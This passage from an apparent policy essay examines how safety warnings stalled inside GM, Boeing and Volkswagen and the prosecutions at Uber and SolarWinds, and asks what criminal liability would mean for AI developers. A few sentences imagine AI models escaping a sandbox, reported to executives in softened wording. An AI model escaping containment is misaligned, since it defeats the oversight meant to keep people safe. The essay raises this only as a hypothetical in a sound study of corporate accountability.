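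In January 2002, every switch sample that the supplier, Delphi, tested fell below GM's specification, according to Fortune (2014). Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* says that a Delphi engineer then reported a turning force as low as 9.5 newton-centimetres, below GM's minimum of 15, and warned that a fix might cause electrical trouble. Changing the switch would also have delayed production. Ray DeGiorgio, GM's engineer for the switch, told Delphi not to change it and signed himself "tired of the switch from hell". Quartz reported that he could approve the part without another signature and without showing anyone the test results.

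Drivers began to complain of stalling almost as soon as the cars went on sale. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), GM's engineers reasoned that a driver whose engine had died could still wrestle the car to the side of the road. Valukas (2014) told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that the engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to "accessory" disabled the airbags. They therefore classed the stalling as a customer convenience issue. GM's rules allowed cost to count against a convenience repair but not a safety repair, and the engineers rejected several fixes because they saw "no acceptable business case".

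At least one employee saw the danger anyway. In 2005 the employee was driving a similar car at 45 miles an hour when it hit a pothole and shut off, and the car behind had to swerve. The employee e-mailed several engineers and managers, calling the fault a serious safety problem and adding "I'm thinking big recall" (quoted in Jennings and Trautman 2016, *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*). This is close to the kind of written warning that gives dissenting staff leverage, but it went to a group, and a recall would have been expensive. GM instead sent dealers a bulletin about lightening customers' key rings.

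In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger spring and plunger, which made the key harder to turn, but he kept the old part number. A changed part normally gets a new number so that people can tell the two versions apart. GM's investigators later found that airbags failed far more often in Cobalts built before the 2008 model year than in later ones. They spent years trying to explain the difference, because the switch appeared to be the same. When they asked DeGiorgio, he said he had never changed it. He has since maintained that he did not remember the change, and he told a reporter that he "didn't lie, cheat, or steal".

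If he did remember, he was in much the same position as the hypothetical engineer who had approved an unsafe test environment. But immunity from prosecution would not have protected the job and reputation he stood to lose.

People outside GM had connected the switch to the airbags as early as 2007. GM's staff knew of a pattern by 2011 and suspected the switch, but they found the cause only in 2013, after an expert working for a dead driver's family took two switches apart and compared them. GM began the recall ten months later, in February 2014, and by the end of March it covered nearly 2.2 million cars in the United States. At the time, GM linked at least 13 deaths to the fault, but the compensation fund it set up that year eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

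### Committees without owners

According to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), Valukas wrote that the ignition switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not work out who had made the decisions. One committee considered changes to cars already in production. Another, VAPIR, brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the car so that someone would notice if a problem in one system affected another. Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) describes how VAPIR's members saw two proposed solutions in March 2005, neither of which improved the switch itself. They missed the most important connection between systems, which was between the ignition and the airbags.

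GM's staff had names for how such meetings ended. In the "GM nod", which the chief executive, Mary Barra, described to the investigators, a room full of people agreed to a plan and then left with no intention of carrying it out. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that the job was someone else's. These habits were much older than the switch. Jennings and Trautman quote Ross Perot, who sat on GM's board in the 1980s, complaining that anyone at GM who saw a snake would first hire a consultant on snakes and then form a committee.

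GM did ask staff to report problems. In May 2004 its vice president for quality in North America told them to treat every issue as a potential defect and to take any problem they couldn't stop themselves to someone who could. It's unclear how far staff believed him. Steven Oakley, the quality manager who drafted the bulletin about key rings, told the investigators he had been reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed GM had forced his predecessor out of the job for doing so.

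At least one warning about other faults did reach GM's board. Thompson and Klayman (2014) reported for Reuters that William McAleer, a former head of GM's corporate quality audits, wrote to the board in 2002 that it should stop shipping unsafe vehicles and recall suspect ones. So information could reach the directors when someone was willing to bypass everyone in between, though McAleer had already left the audit role when he wrote.

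Money was tight at GM throughout. Bloomberg (2014) reported that in about 2000, while the cars were still being designed, their chief engineer told more than a dozen managers to build them for less. Several engineers told Valukas that GM later cut so many of their colleagues that those who remained were overworked. He found no explicit decision to trade safety for cost, but he could not rule out that cost-cutting had delayed the repair.

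### What GM's staff avoided writing

In February 2005 GM warned its dealers that the Cobalt's engine might stall. GM's product investigators removed the word "stall" from the bulletin about key rings that the company sent dealers that December, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). The manager who drafted the bulletin called "stall" a "hot" word that might suggest a recall was needed, and others at GM worried that it might attract the attention of the federal car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

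In 2008 GM gave its engineers a presentation on how to write about faults, which included a list of words to avoid. CNNMoney's *"Deathtrap," "widowmaker," "rolling sarcophagus"* (2014) reports that the list included "Hindenburg" and "Kevorkianesque", but also "safety", "serious" and "failure". KSL's *GM recall investigation reveals banned words* notes that "defect" was listed because a court might regard it as an admission. Fox Business' *GM to engineers* quotes the approved substitute, "does not perform to design".

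GM said it discouraged the listed words because they were vague, and some of its advice was good. Its model sentence described windscreen wipers that ran for three or four seconds and then quit for seven or eight minutes, which is much more informative than "deathtrap". But a manager with 200 such reports needs to know which ones describe a defect that could kill someone. If engineers avoid the word "safety", she has to work that out herself, and GM's own engineers got it wrong for years with the Cobalt.

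Some employees went further and took no notes at critical safety meetings because they thought GM's lawyers did not want any. The investigators found no order against taking notes. Boosting Learning (2014) quotes their conclusion that the supposed ban had become an "urban myth" that employees passed on to one another. An AI developer's lawyers could easily start a similar myth with a single remark to one team about "being careful in e-mail." After a few years of retelling, the remark might become an unwritten rule that nobody feels able to repeal.

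GM's staff had good reason to be wary of putting things in writing. In a 1973 memo, a junior engineer named Edward Ivey valued each life at $200,000 and estimated that deaths in fuel-tank fires cost the company $2.40 per car. A company lawyer who came across the memo in 1981 wrote that it was potentially among the most damaging documents GM could ever have to produce. The lawyer's comment came out in a Florida lawsuit in 1998 and undermined GM's defence that Ivey had been speaking only for himself. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury relied on both documents when it awarded $4.9 billion, later reduced to about $1.2 billion, to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu.

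All of these examples involve fear of civil suits or of an expensive recall. GM itself would have paid in either case, and nobody seems to have told the engineers that careless wording could send them to prison. The caution also had less effect on whether warnings reached the top than it first appears. Removing "stall" misled dealers and the regulator, but GM's engineers already knew that the cars stalled. The training took place two years after DeGiorgio changed the switch, so it can't explain the mistakes of 2002 to 2006. It may have slowed the later investigation, since the investigators had to reconstruct old decisions from meetings with few notes.

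### Lawyers who settled

Families of people who had died began to sue, and GM's lawyers learned about the crashes case by case. They could settle claims of up to about $5 million without the approval of the general counsel, Michael Millikin. They approved one settlement for that amount, but Millikin did not learn of the Cobalt lawsuits until January 2014, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2014). By 2011 outside lawyers had warned GM that juries might award punitive damages because it had gone so long without fixing the problem. In-house lawyers knew of this warning, but nobody took it to senior executives.

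Senator Claire McCaskill told the Senate hearing that a culture of "lawyering up" to limit liability had killed innocent customers, Time reported. An article for company lawyers in ACC Docket offers an explanation that doesn't involve a cover-up, which is that junior lawyers tend to stay within the normal chain of command unless they are nearly certain of a problem. The $5 million limit probably made this worse because it sorted cases by what they cost GM, so a fault that killed people one at a time in cheap cars could stay below the limit for years.

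Fear of lawsuits could also push GM to deal with the problem. The outside lawyers' warning about punitive damages was one of the strongest reasons anyone gave the company to act before 2013, and GM finally learned what was wrong with its own switch through a lawsuit. Without claims from victims, GM would have had less reason to avoid the word "stall", but perhaps no plaintiffs' expert would have taken the switch apart.

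GM dismissed 15 people after the Valukas report, including a vice president for regulatory affairs and a senior lawyer, and disciplined five more. It had already agreed to pay a $35 million civil penalty for failing to tell NHTSA about the defect within five working days. In September 2015 federal prosecutors charged GM with fraud and with concealing the defect from NHTSA, but did not charge any individuals. They settled the case through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which GM forfeited $900 million and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if the company met certain conditions for three years.

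### How MCAS grew

Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the plane's larger engines tended to lift its nose in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS pushed the nose down. In the original design it would act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, when two separate measurements agreed that it should. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped one of the measurements, and let it move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. MCAS could now activate repeatedly based on a single sensor, which measured the angle at which the wing meets the air. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* describes how, in both crashes, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS forced the plane into repeated dives until the pilots could no longer recover.

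The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating how this happened, collected about 600,000 pages of records, and published their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's senior Republicans called the report partisan overreach that went beyond other reviews, according to Fortune (2020), so its judgements of motive warrant more caution than the e-mails it prints.

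In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The outcome was "catastrophic", meaning he would have lost the aircraft. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several of Boeing's authorised representatives, employees who approve work on behalf of the FAA, knew of the result, but there is no sign that anyone told the agency.

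In December 2015 one of these representatives asked in an e-mail whether a single failed sensor could set MCAS off, or whether the system made some kind of check. Boeing went ahead with one sensor anyway. The following June, after a test flight, engineers discussed whether repeated activations were a safety matter. One doubted that they were, except that a pilot who kept countering the software might end up with the tail badly out of position. That is roughly what later happened to both crews. The engineer had described the danger but set it aside, much as GM's engineers had described a stalling car and called it inconvenient.

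The House committee found that Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved the stronger version of MCAS without fully understanding it. He told committee staff he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Nobody needed to hide the danger from him, because the test pilot's result, the sensor question and the new 2.5-degree limit were known to different people, and anyone who knew only one of them could think the design reasonable.

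### How Boeing's staff described it

Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the older 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator time, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if they needed it. In 2013 staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and training, so they agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. This looks like GM's treatment of "stall", but Boeing's staff were thinking of training costs rather than lawsuits.

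In March 2016 the MAX's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. He learned only that November, in a simulator, how much Boeing had widened the range of conditions in which MCAS could activate. Prosecutors later charged both Boeing and Forkner with deceiving the FAA, and a jury acquitted Forkner.

After the first crash, in October 2018, the information was easier to put together. In December, the FAA estimated that the MAX might have around 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. This was a very clear warning, and it reached officials who could have grounded the planes. But they let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, assuming that pilots who had read a new bulletin would cope in the meantime. The second crash happened in March 2019, before the new software was ready.

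Boeing had also known since 2017 that, on most MAXs, an alert meant to tell pilots when the plane's two sensors disagreed did not work. Its staff decided that this was not a safety problem and planned to fix it in 2020. They did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

### Ewbank and Pierson

Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, had worked on a system called synthetic airspeed, which calculates a plane's speed from other instruments and can help detect a faulty sensor. After the second crash, he filed an internal ethics complaint saying that managers had rejected the system for the MAX because of its cost and because it might require more pilot training. He also wrote that fear of retaliation was high, despite official assurances. His complaint came too late to prevent either crash, but managers had heard the case for the system years earlier and turned it down.

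Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, near Seattle, where Boeing assembled the MAX. In 2018 the factory was short of parts and behind schedule, and exhausted staff were working long overtime while Boeing raised production towards 52 planes a month. In June Pierson e-mailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 programme, to recommend stopping the line. He wrote that for the first time in his life he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. When they met in July, Pierson said the armed forces would stop work in such conditions. By Pierson's account, Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

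Pierson retired that summer. After the first crash he wrote to Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and in February 2019 to the board, again asking the company to halt production. Company lawyers spoke to him, and the factory kept running. The second plane crashed less than three weeks after he wrote to the board.

Investigators have not found that conditions at the factory caused either crash, and Boeing denies a connection, though Pierson disagrees. His case is still an unusually clear test of upward reporting. He was a senior employee who put a specific concern in writing, proposed a remedy and went in turn to the head of the programme, the chief executive and the directors. A researcher at an AI developer could hardly report a concern better, yet Pierson's reports made almost no difference because the people he told did not want to stop.

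Most people who felt pressure at Boeing were in a weaker position. In a 2016 company survey of authorised representatives, 39 per cent said they had experienced "undue pressure", according to The New Daily (2020). In the same survey, 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure, which bears more directly on silence. The survey covered only employees with authority delegated by the FAA, who probably face more pressure than most because they can hold up a plane, so the percentages can't be applied to Boeing's engineers in general.

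Congress later had the FAA appoint a panel of outside experts, who reported in February 2024. They found a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company over safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the management of its authorised representatives, which left managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against them, but the panel thought managers could still do so through pay and layoff decisions. It also found that staff were confused about Boeing's several reporting systems and often doubted that they were anonymous. The panel found these problems more than three years after the House report, when Boeing's staff already knew what ignoring warnings could lead to.

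### Classifying the breaks

The table groups the main points where warnings stopped by the cause that the evidence seems to support most strongly, and lists a second cause that may have contributed.

| Where the warning stopped | Main cause | Possible second cause |
|---|---|---|
| GM, 2002: one engineer approves a switch below specification | Schedule | Fragmented knowledge, since nobody else saw the tests |
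| GM, 2004–05: committees treat stalling as an inconvenience | Fragmented knowledge | Cost |
| GM, 2005: the quality manager does not push hard | Fear of managers | Cost |
| GM, 2005: staff remove "stall" from a bulletin | Fear of the regulator and a recall | Fear of civil suits |
| GM, 2006: the changed part keeps its old number | Unknown | Fear of managers, if he was hiding the earlier mistake |
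| GM, 2011–13: lawyers do not alert senior executives | Fragmented knowledge | Fear of civil suits |
| Boeing, 2012–16: the chief engineer and the FAA do not learn of the simulator result | Fragmented knowledge | Schedule and cost |
| Boeing, 2013: staff play down MCAS | Cost of training and certification | Schedule |
| Boeing, 2015–16: engineers set aside the sensor question | Fragmented knowledge | Schedule |
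| Boeing, 2016: representatives hesitate to report pressure | Fear of managers | Schedule |
| Boeing, 2018–19: executives reject Pierson's advice | Schedule and cost | None evident |

Several of these entries are judgement calls. Fragmented knowledge and cost are especially hard to separate, because a company short of money employs fewer people to combine what different teams know. GM's lawyers could also go in another row by 2012, because prosecutors dated GM's concealment of the defect from that spring, when some of its staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags.

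Fear of prosecution does not appear in the table, but its absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the investigators at GM relied heavily on interviews, and few people would volunteer that they had kept quiet to stay out of prison. By the spring of 2014 prosecutors were also looking into the recall. An engineer who told the investigators that he had not understood how the airbags worked was giving the safest answer for him, whether or not it was true. Tim Murphy, the congressman who chaired the hearing on the Valukas report, said the report could have been subtitled "Don't Assume Malfeasance When Incompetence Will Do", according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). He still wanted to know whether GM's lawyers had deliberately withheld information in earlier lawsuits. But documents from 2004 and 2005, written long before anyone was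 under investigation, also describe the stalling as a convenience problem, so the engineers did not invent their misunderstanding afterwards.

### What the two cases imply about prison

Since 2000, US law has allowed up to 15 years in prison for deliberately misleading NHTSA about a defect that has killed or seriously injured someone, but it's hard to find anyone at GM who behaved as if they might be jailed. People who favour jailing executives can therefore point out that managers at GM and Boeing had little reason to fear prison, yet their staff were not candid. Removing the threat of jail, or never making it, doesn't by itself get bad news to senior executives.

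Opponents can accept this and point to the word "stall". GM's staff changed what they wrote, and sometimes stopped writing, because of lawsuits that would have cost them nothing personally. People who did that to save their employer money might well go further to keep themselves or their boss out of prison. But GM's caution arose from civil suits in which almost any document could become evidence against the company. A law that threatened a handful of executives would give most engineers no new legal reason to watch their words, though GM's myth about note-taking suggests that staff can become cautious without a legal reason.

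The effect of such a law would have depended a good deal on what prosecutors had to prove. If the crime had required knowledge, GM's top executives would have been in little danger, since by most accounts they did not know about the switch. A rule like the one used to convict John Park of Acme Markets, which requires no proof of knowledge, would have given them a reason to ask why Cobalts kept stalling and to put somebody in charge of finding out. That might have brought together the engineers who knew about the switch and those who knew about the airbags. Whistleblower protections would not have done this, because neither group realised it had anything to report.

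Pierson's case is the better test of a crime that requires knowledge, because Campbell and Muilenburg had his warnings in writing, under his name. If either had believed a prosecutor might one day read those warnings to a jury, he might have slowed the factory down or had the letters sent unopened to a lawyer.

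## Who was prosecuted: Volkswagen, Boeing and corporate security chiefs

Neither Campbell nor Muilenburg faced criminal charges. In 2022 Muilenburg paid $1 million to settle a civil case over what he had told investors about the MAX, without admitting wrongdoing. Mark Forkner, the technical pilot, was the only Boeing employee put on trial, and prosecutors relied heavily on his unusually frank chat messages. If prosecutors usually charge people like Forkner, executives will seldom be at risk while the person with the bad news is safe. Volkswagen (VW) offers the most evidence about whom prosecutors charge, because those in two countries have charged people there at almost every level.

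### Volkswagen's engineers told their bosses

In 2006, the supervisors in charge of developing a VW diesel engine for the American market realised that no design they could sell would meet strict new US limits on nitrogen oxides, so they had engineers write software to cheat the official test. Regulators test cars on rollers, using a published sequence of speeds. The software ran the emissions controls properly when it recognised that sequence and cut them back on the road, where the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. VW, Audi and Porsche, all part of the same group, sold about 585,000 cars in the United States with such software, known in US law as a defeat device.

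Volkswagen employees could pass bad news up to managers quite easily, judging by the statement of facts that VW agreed with the US Department of Justice when it pleaded guilty in 2017. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by e-mail that the software, which VW had borrowed from Audi, was "pure" cheating of the test cycle and could not go into the American cars in that form. That autumn lower-level engineers, supported by their supervisors, took their objections to the head of engine development. At a meeting in November, that manager heard how the software worked, decided to go ahead with it, and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

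These engineers had a specific objection, colleagues who agreed and a meeting with someone who could stop the project, but they had no leverage. The instruction not to get caught suggests that the head of engine development saw the legal danger but thought discovery unlikely. The engineers were in much the same position as the hypothetical engineer whose memo fails because the executive has only a 10 per cent chance of conviction.

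By July 2012 engineers suspected that the software was damaging customers' cars by keeping some of them in test mode on the road. They explained this to two senior supervisors with a document showing how the software worked, and each supervisor told them to destroy the document. The engineers then refined the software to check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since cars aren't steered when they are tested on rollers. Some of the engineers were uneasy about this and asked for a decision from higher up. They got permission in April 2013.

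At a later trial in Germany, the engineers said they had warned of the consequences, while their bosses said illegality had never come up, according to Deutsche Wirtschaftsnachrichten's *Urteile im VW-Skandal*. The accounts still conflicted after 174 days of hearings and about 150 witnesses.

### Liang, Schmidt and the plea of following orders

The engineer James Liang calibrated the device to recognise the American tests. He moved to California in 2008 to help launch the cars, attended some of the meetings at which colleagues lied to regulators, and helped keep up the deception after an independent study showed that emissions were higher on the road than in tests. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2016. According to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy* (2017), the judge took account of his help in the cases against VW and others, and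 sentenced him to 40 months in prison.

DW's *Detroit court* (2017) notes that prosecutors had asked for no more than three years and a fine of $20,000, but the judge sentenced Liang to 40 months and fined him $200,000. Amwal Al Ghad's *Volkswagen engineer sentenced to 40-month prison term in diesel case* describes him as one of the lowest-ranking of the eight people charged in the United States by then. A prosecutor said that prison would send "a powerful deterrent message" to the industry. Engineers elsewhere may well have concluded that they should not build such things, but they may also have noticed that Liang went to prison despite confessing early and helping the authorities.

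Oliver Schmidt, a more senior figure, managed VW's emissions compliance in the United States from 2012 until early 2015 and then returned to Germany. US authorities arrested him at a Florida airport in January 2017. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to breaking the Clean Air Act, and his lawyers asked for no more than 40 months, according to Autocar's *Dieselgate*. *A Volkswagen Executive Got a 7-Year Sentence* (Davies, 2017) reports that the judge gave Schmidt seven years and a $400,000 fine, the maximum under his plea deal.

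Schmidt wrote to the judge that he felt "misused" by VW. Gizmodo Australia quotes his claim that senior supervisors and a high-ranking company lawyer had approved the script he followed when he met a regulator. Following orders is not a defence to fraud, though it can sometimes reduce a sentence. According to Bizcommunity, prosecutors replied that he had led the cover-up in the summer of 2015 and had sent managers in Germany detailed updates on what he had told regulators. Schmidt had lied to the government but had been candid with his superiors. His updates helped to convict him, but they also support his claim that his superiors knew what he was doing.

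Five of the other six people then facing American charges were still at large. Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States, so VW's managers were fairly safe as long as they stayed at home. Liang lived in California, and Schmidt came to Florida on holiday. Location, not just rank, helps explain why these two went to an American prison and their superiors did not.

### Scripts, deletions and a dismissed employee

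On 18 August 2015, senior VW supervisors approved a script that would keep the device secret at a meeting with California's air regulator the next day. An employee disregarded the script at the meeting and explained that some cars controlled emissions differently in laboratory tests than on the road. Regulators had been asking about the difference for more than a year, and VW had given them false technical explanations.

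The company's American lawyers then drafted a legal hold, an instruction to keep all documents relevant to a case. Before the hold reached staff in Germany, an in-house lawyer there told engineers that it was imminent and they should check their documents. Several took this to mean they should delete the documents. About 40 people at VW and Audi deleted thousands of files, and at least two of them asked an outside engineering firm to delete its copies. VW later recovered many of the files its staff had deleted. At another meeting, an employee asked what to do with new documents that might harm the company. The lawyer advised keeping new data on USB drives and saving only final versions on VW's system, and then only if "necessary".

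VW accepted in the statement of facts that these employees were protecting both themselves and the company from legal consequences. This links personal legal risk to lost information much more directly than any evidence from General Motors. But the heads of engine development, who had the power to stop the sales, had known about the device for years, so the deletions hid it from investigators but not from them.

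Daniel Donovan, who worked for VW in the United States, claimed in a lawsuit that the company fired him because he had refused to take part in deletions and had reported them to a supervisor. Krisher (2016), in *Ex-worker says VW destroyed documents, obstructed justice*, reports his allegation that the deletions went on for three days after US authorities publicly accused VW of cheating. He lost his job that December, within three months of the authorities' accusation. VW said his departure had nothing to do with diesel emissions.

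### Winterkorn's weekend post and Stadler's confession

US prosecutors charged Martin Winterkorn, VW's chief executive until September 2015, with conspiracy and wire fraud in 2018. German prosecutors charged him with serious fraud a year later. They alleged that he knew about the software by May 2014, according to *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025). He has always denied responsibility. His trial began in 2024 but stopped after a few days because of his health. The court has since provisionally discontinued the case because he is unfit to stand trial.

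VW has said that a memo about the emissions discrepancies went into Winterkorn's weekend mail on 23 May 2014, but that no record shows whether he read it. A researcher at an AI developer who asks an executive to reply to a memo, or raises it at a meeting with minutes, makes it much harder to dispute later what the executive knew.

Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, confessed in 2023. He told a Munich court through his lawyer that he had not known the cars were manipulated, but had recognised that they might be and accepted that possibility. He had let Audi keep selling them after the scandal broke. Under German law, knowingly accepting such a possibility can count as a form of intent. In return for the confession, the court gave him a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and ordered him to pay €1.1 million. The judgment is now final, according to cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess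 im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*.

Under a rule like the one applied to Stadler, a softened warning does little to protect an executive. If "containment anomaly, patched" made her suspect that models were escaping, she could face nearly the same risk of prosecution as if she had read the full account.

### The Braunschweig verdicts

In May 2025, after a trial of nearly four years, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former VW managers of fraud. Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, received four and a half years in prison, more than prosecutors had requested. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that Hanno Jelden, a senior engineer, received two years and seven months. Fortune (2025) names Heinz-Jakob Neusser among those given suspended sentences. Neusser, the VW brand's former head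 of development, was the most senior of the four defendants and received the lightest sentence, one year and three months.

When each man learned about the software may have mattered more than his rank. The court counted his fraud from that moment, according to the dpa-AFX news agency's *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025). Under such a rule, people close to the technical work will usually be guilty first and for longest, because they usually know first, while an executive who learns late has less to answer for. A law for AI developers that depended on knowledge could easily have the same effect, with heads of research teams receiving the heaviest sentences.

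The fourth defendant, a former department head, received a suspended sentence of one year and ten months. He was the first VW employee to admit the fraud to US authorities. He was convicted despite this admission, though he had also taken part in the fraud before making it. The US statement of facts does not name the employee who departed from the script on 19 August, so it is unclear whether this defendant was that employee.

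All four defendants called themselves scapegoats. The presiding judge, Christian Schütz, partly agreed, saying that other people with key roles had never faced charges. He also complained that witnesses had deliberately given false or imprecise evidence because they had been involved themselves, and that one had lied shamelessly to the court. Prosecutors had dropped some earlier cases in return for payments, which raised the suspicion that witnesses were testifying as a favour. Dozens of the defendants' colleagues had been threatened with prison, but this evidently did not make them candid in court.

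The convictions are under appeal. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Landgericht Braunschweig* (2026) describes the opening of a third large fraud trial in April 2026, against five defendants, including a supplier. A fifth trial, of six former VW managers and employees, began on 24 November 2026. Prosecutors accuse them of, among other things, knowing about the device and failing to stop production, and they deny it. According to dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*, hearings may last until December 2028, and prosecutors have also opened more than 30 cases over false testimony. A conviction in 2028 for ignoring a warning in 2007 would come too late to help the person who gave it, and an executive who expects such delays may not fear prosecution much.

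### Forkner's chat messages

Prosecutors indicted Forkner in October 2021. They said he had learned in November 2016 that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds, and had kept this from the FAA so that airlines would not have to pay for more pilot training. He faced four counts of wire fraud at trial, each carrying a maximum of 20 years in prison. The case centered on an exchange with his deputy, Patrik Gustavsson, after a strange simulator session, in which Forkner wrote, "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." In other messages he called airline officials idiots and compared FAA engineers at a presentation to "dogs watching TV".

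The House committee that investigated Boeing had treated the simulator session as the moment when Forkner learned of the change. At trial, however, a Boeing test pilot testified that the simulator had malfunctioned, that Forkner had reported the fault, and that MCAS could not have activated in the conditions he was simulating. David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer, testified that Forkner had later phoned him and that he had confirmed MCAS's extension to low speeds. AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* recounts that nobody could produce an email or note of the call, and that Boeing's engineers had kept sending Forkner's group a document that left out the change. In March 2022 the jury acquitted him in under two hours. Flying magazine reports that one juror saw the whole affair as more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication".

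Boeing's staff could reasonably conclude from the indictment that a joke typed late at night may become evidence in a criminal case years later. The trial also gives reasons to write some things down. Forkner's report of the simulator fault was probably among his lawyers' most useful documents. If Loffing had followed his call with a two-line e-mail, Forkner would have had clear written notice of the change, and either he would have told the FAA or prosecutors would have had a much stronger case.

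Nobody seems to have measured whether Boeing's employees became more guarded in writing after the case. The outside experts who reported in 2024 did not attribute staff's distrust of Boeing's reporting systems to the chats. It is therefore plausible, but apparently unproven, that the prosecution silenced people at Boeing. The messages were also a poor example of upward reporting, because Forkner was complaining to a deputy. A law that encouraged him to complain to the chief engineer would have done more for safety than one that only made his messages more polite.

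### Boeing's own case

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and, on the same day, filed a deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing admitted that two employees had misled the FAA and accepted responsibility for their conduct. The agreement explicitly cleared senior management. In May 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme, and in July Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor, who had presided over Forkner's trial, rejected the plea deal in December, partly because it gave Boeing a veto over the choice of an independent monitor.

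In May 2025 the government settled for a non-prosecution agreement instead. Boeing agreed to pay or invest about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and compliance work, and could choose its own compliance consultant. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November because he thought the law gave him no choice. But he wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe.

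The government had argued for going easier on Boeing because a jury had acquitted Forkner, a pilot it had charged, which it said made a trial risky. O'Connor found this argument unserious. Boeing had signed a confession, and Forkner's defence, that he was a scapegoat for Boeing's corporate culture, matched the government's own theory of the case against the company.

Relatives of people who died in the crashes appealed and lost in March 2026. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that prosecutors had respected the relatives' right to be consulted and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal itself. The court later declined to rehear the case, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026).

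### Joe Sullivan and the breach at Uber

A company's chief security officer has the awkward job of hearing bad news from staff and deciding how to present it to the chief executive and sometimes to the government. The head of safety or security at an AI developer has much the same job.

Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, was Uber's chief security officer. In November 2016 he testified under oath to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating an earlier theft of Uber's data. Ten days later hackers e-mailed him to say that Uber had been breached again. They had obtained the records of about 57 million users and drivers. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, and then had Uber pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws. He also had the hackers sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The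 FTC learned of the breach a year later, when Uber's next chief executive dismissed Sullivan and disclosed it.

In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and of concealing a felony. Prosecutors showed that he had told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out" and that people outside the security team were to be told the investigation did not exist. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

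Many security officers thought Sullivan had taken the blame for a decision his superior knew about. Prosecutors never charged Kalanick, and they gave immunity to an Uber lawyer who had worked on the response and who testified against Sullivan. The judge also questioned why Kalanick had not been charged. But Sullivan was not prosecuted for being candid inside the company. If he had told the FTC about the breach that week, his team's blunt notes about it would probably not have harmed him. An AI developer's security chief who assures an official that the sandbox is secure, and then reads the researcher's memo, would have a similar reason to call the official.

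### Timothy Brown and the SolarWinds messages

The case against Timothy Brown comes closer to punishing candour. He was responsible for security at SolarWinds, a software company whose updates Russian hackers used to get into its customers' networks, including those of US government agencies. SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and Brown for misleading investors about its defences. The case was civil, so he faced fines and a ban from running public companies rather than prison.

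The SEC based much of its complaint on internal documents. An engineer had warned in a 2018 presentation, which Brown received, that the company's remote access set-up was "not very secure". Brown had written in another presentation that the state of security left critical assets "very vulnerable". Both were doing their jobs, since getting money to repair a weakness requires describing it. A group of security officers told the court that staff would stop writing down such assessments if regulators could quote them against the people who wrote them.

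Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He threw out the claims about how SolarWinds had described the attack after discovering it, because he thought they relied on hindsight. He allowed the SEC to pursue one set of fraud claims, over a website statement in which the company praised its passwords and access controls while its staff were describing both as poor. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether Brown had misled anyone.

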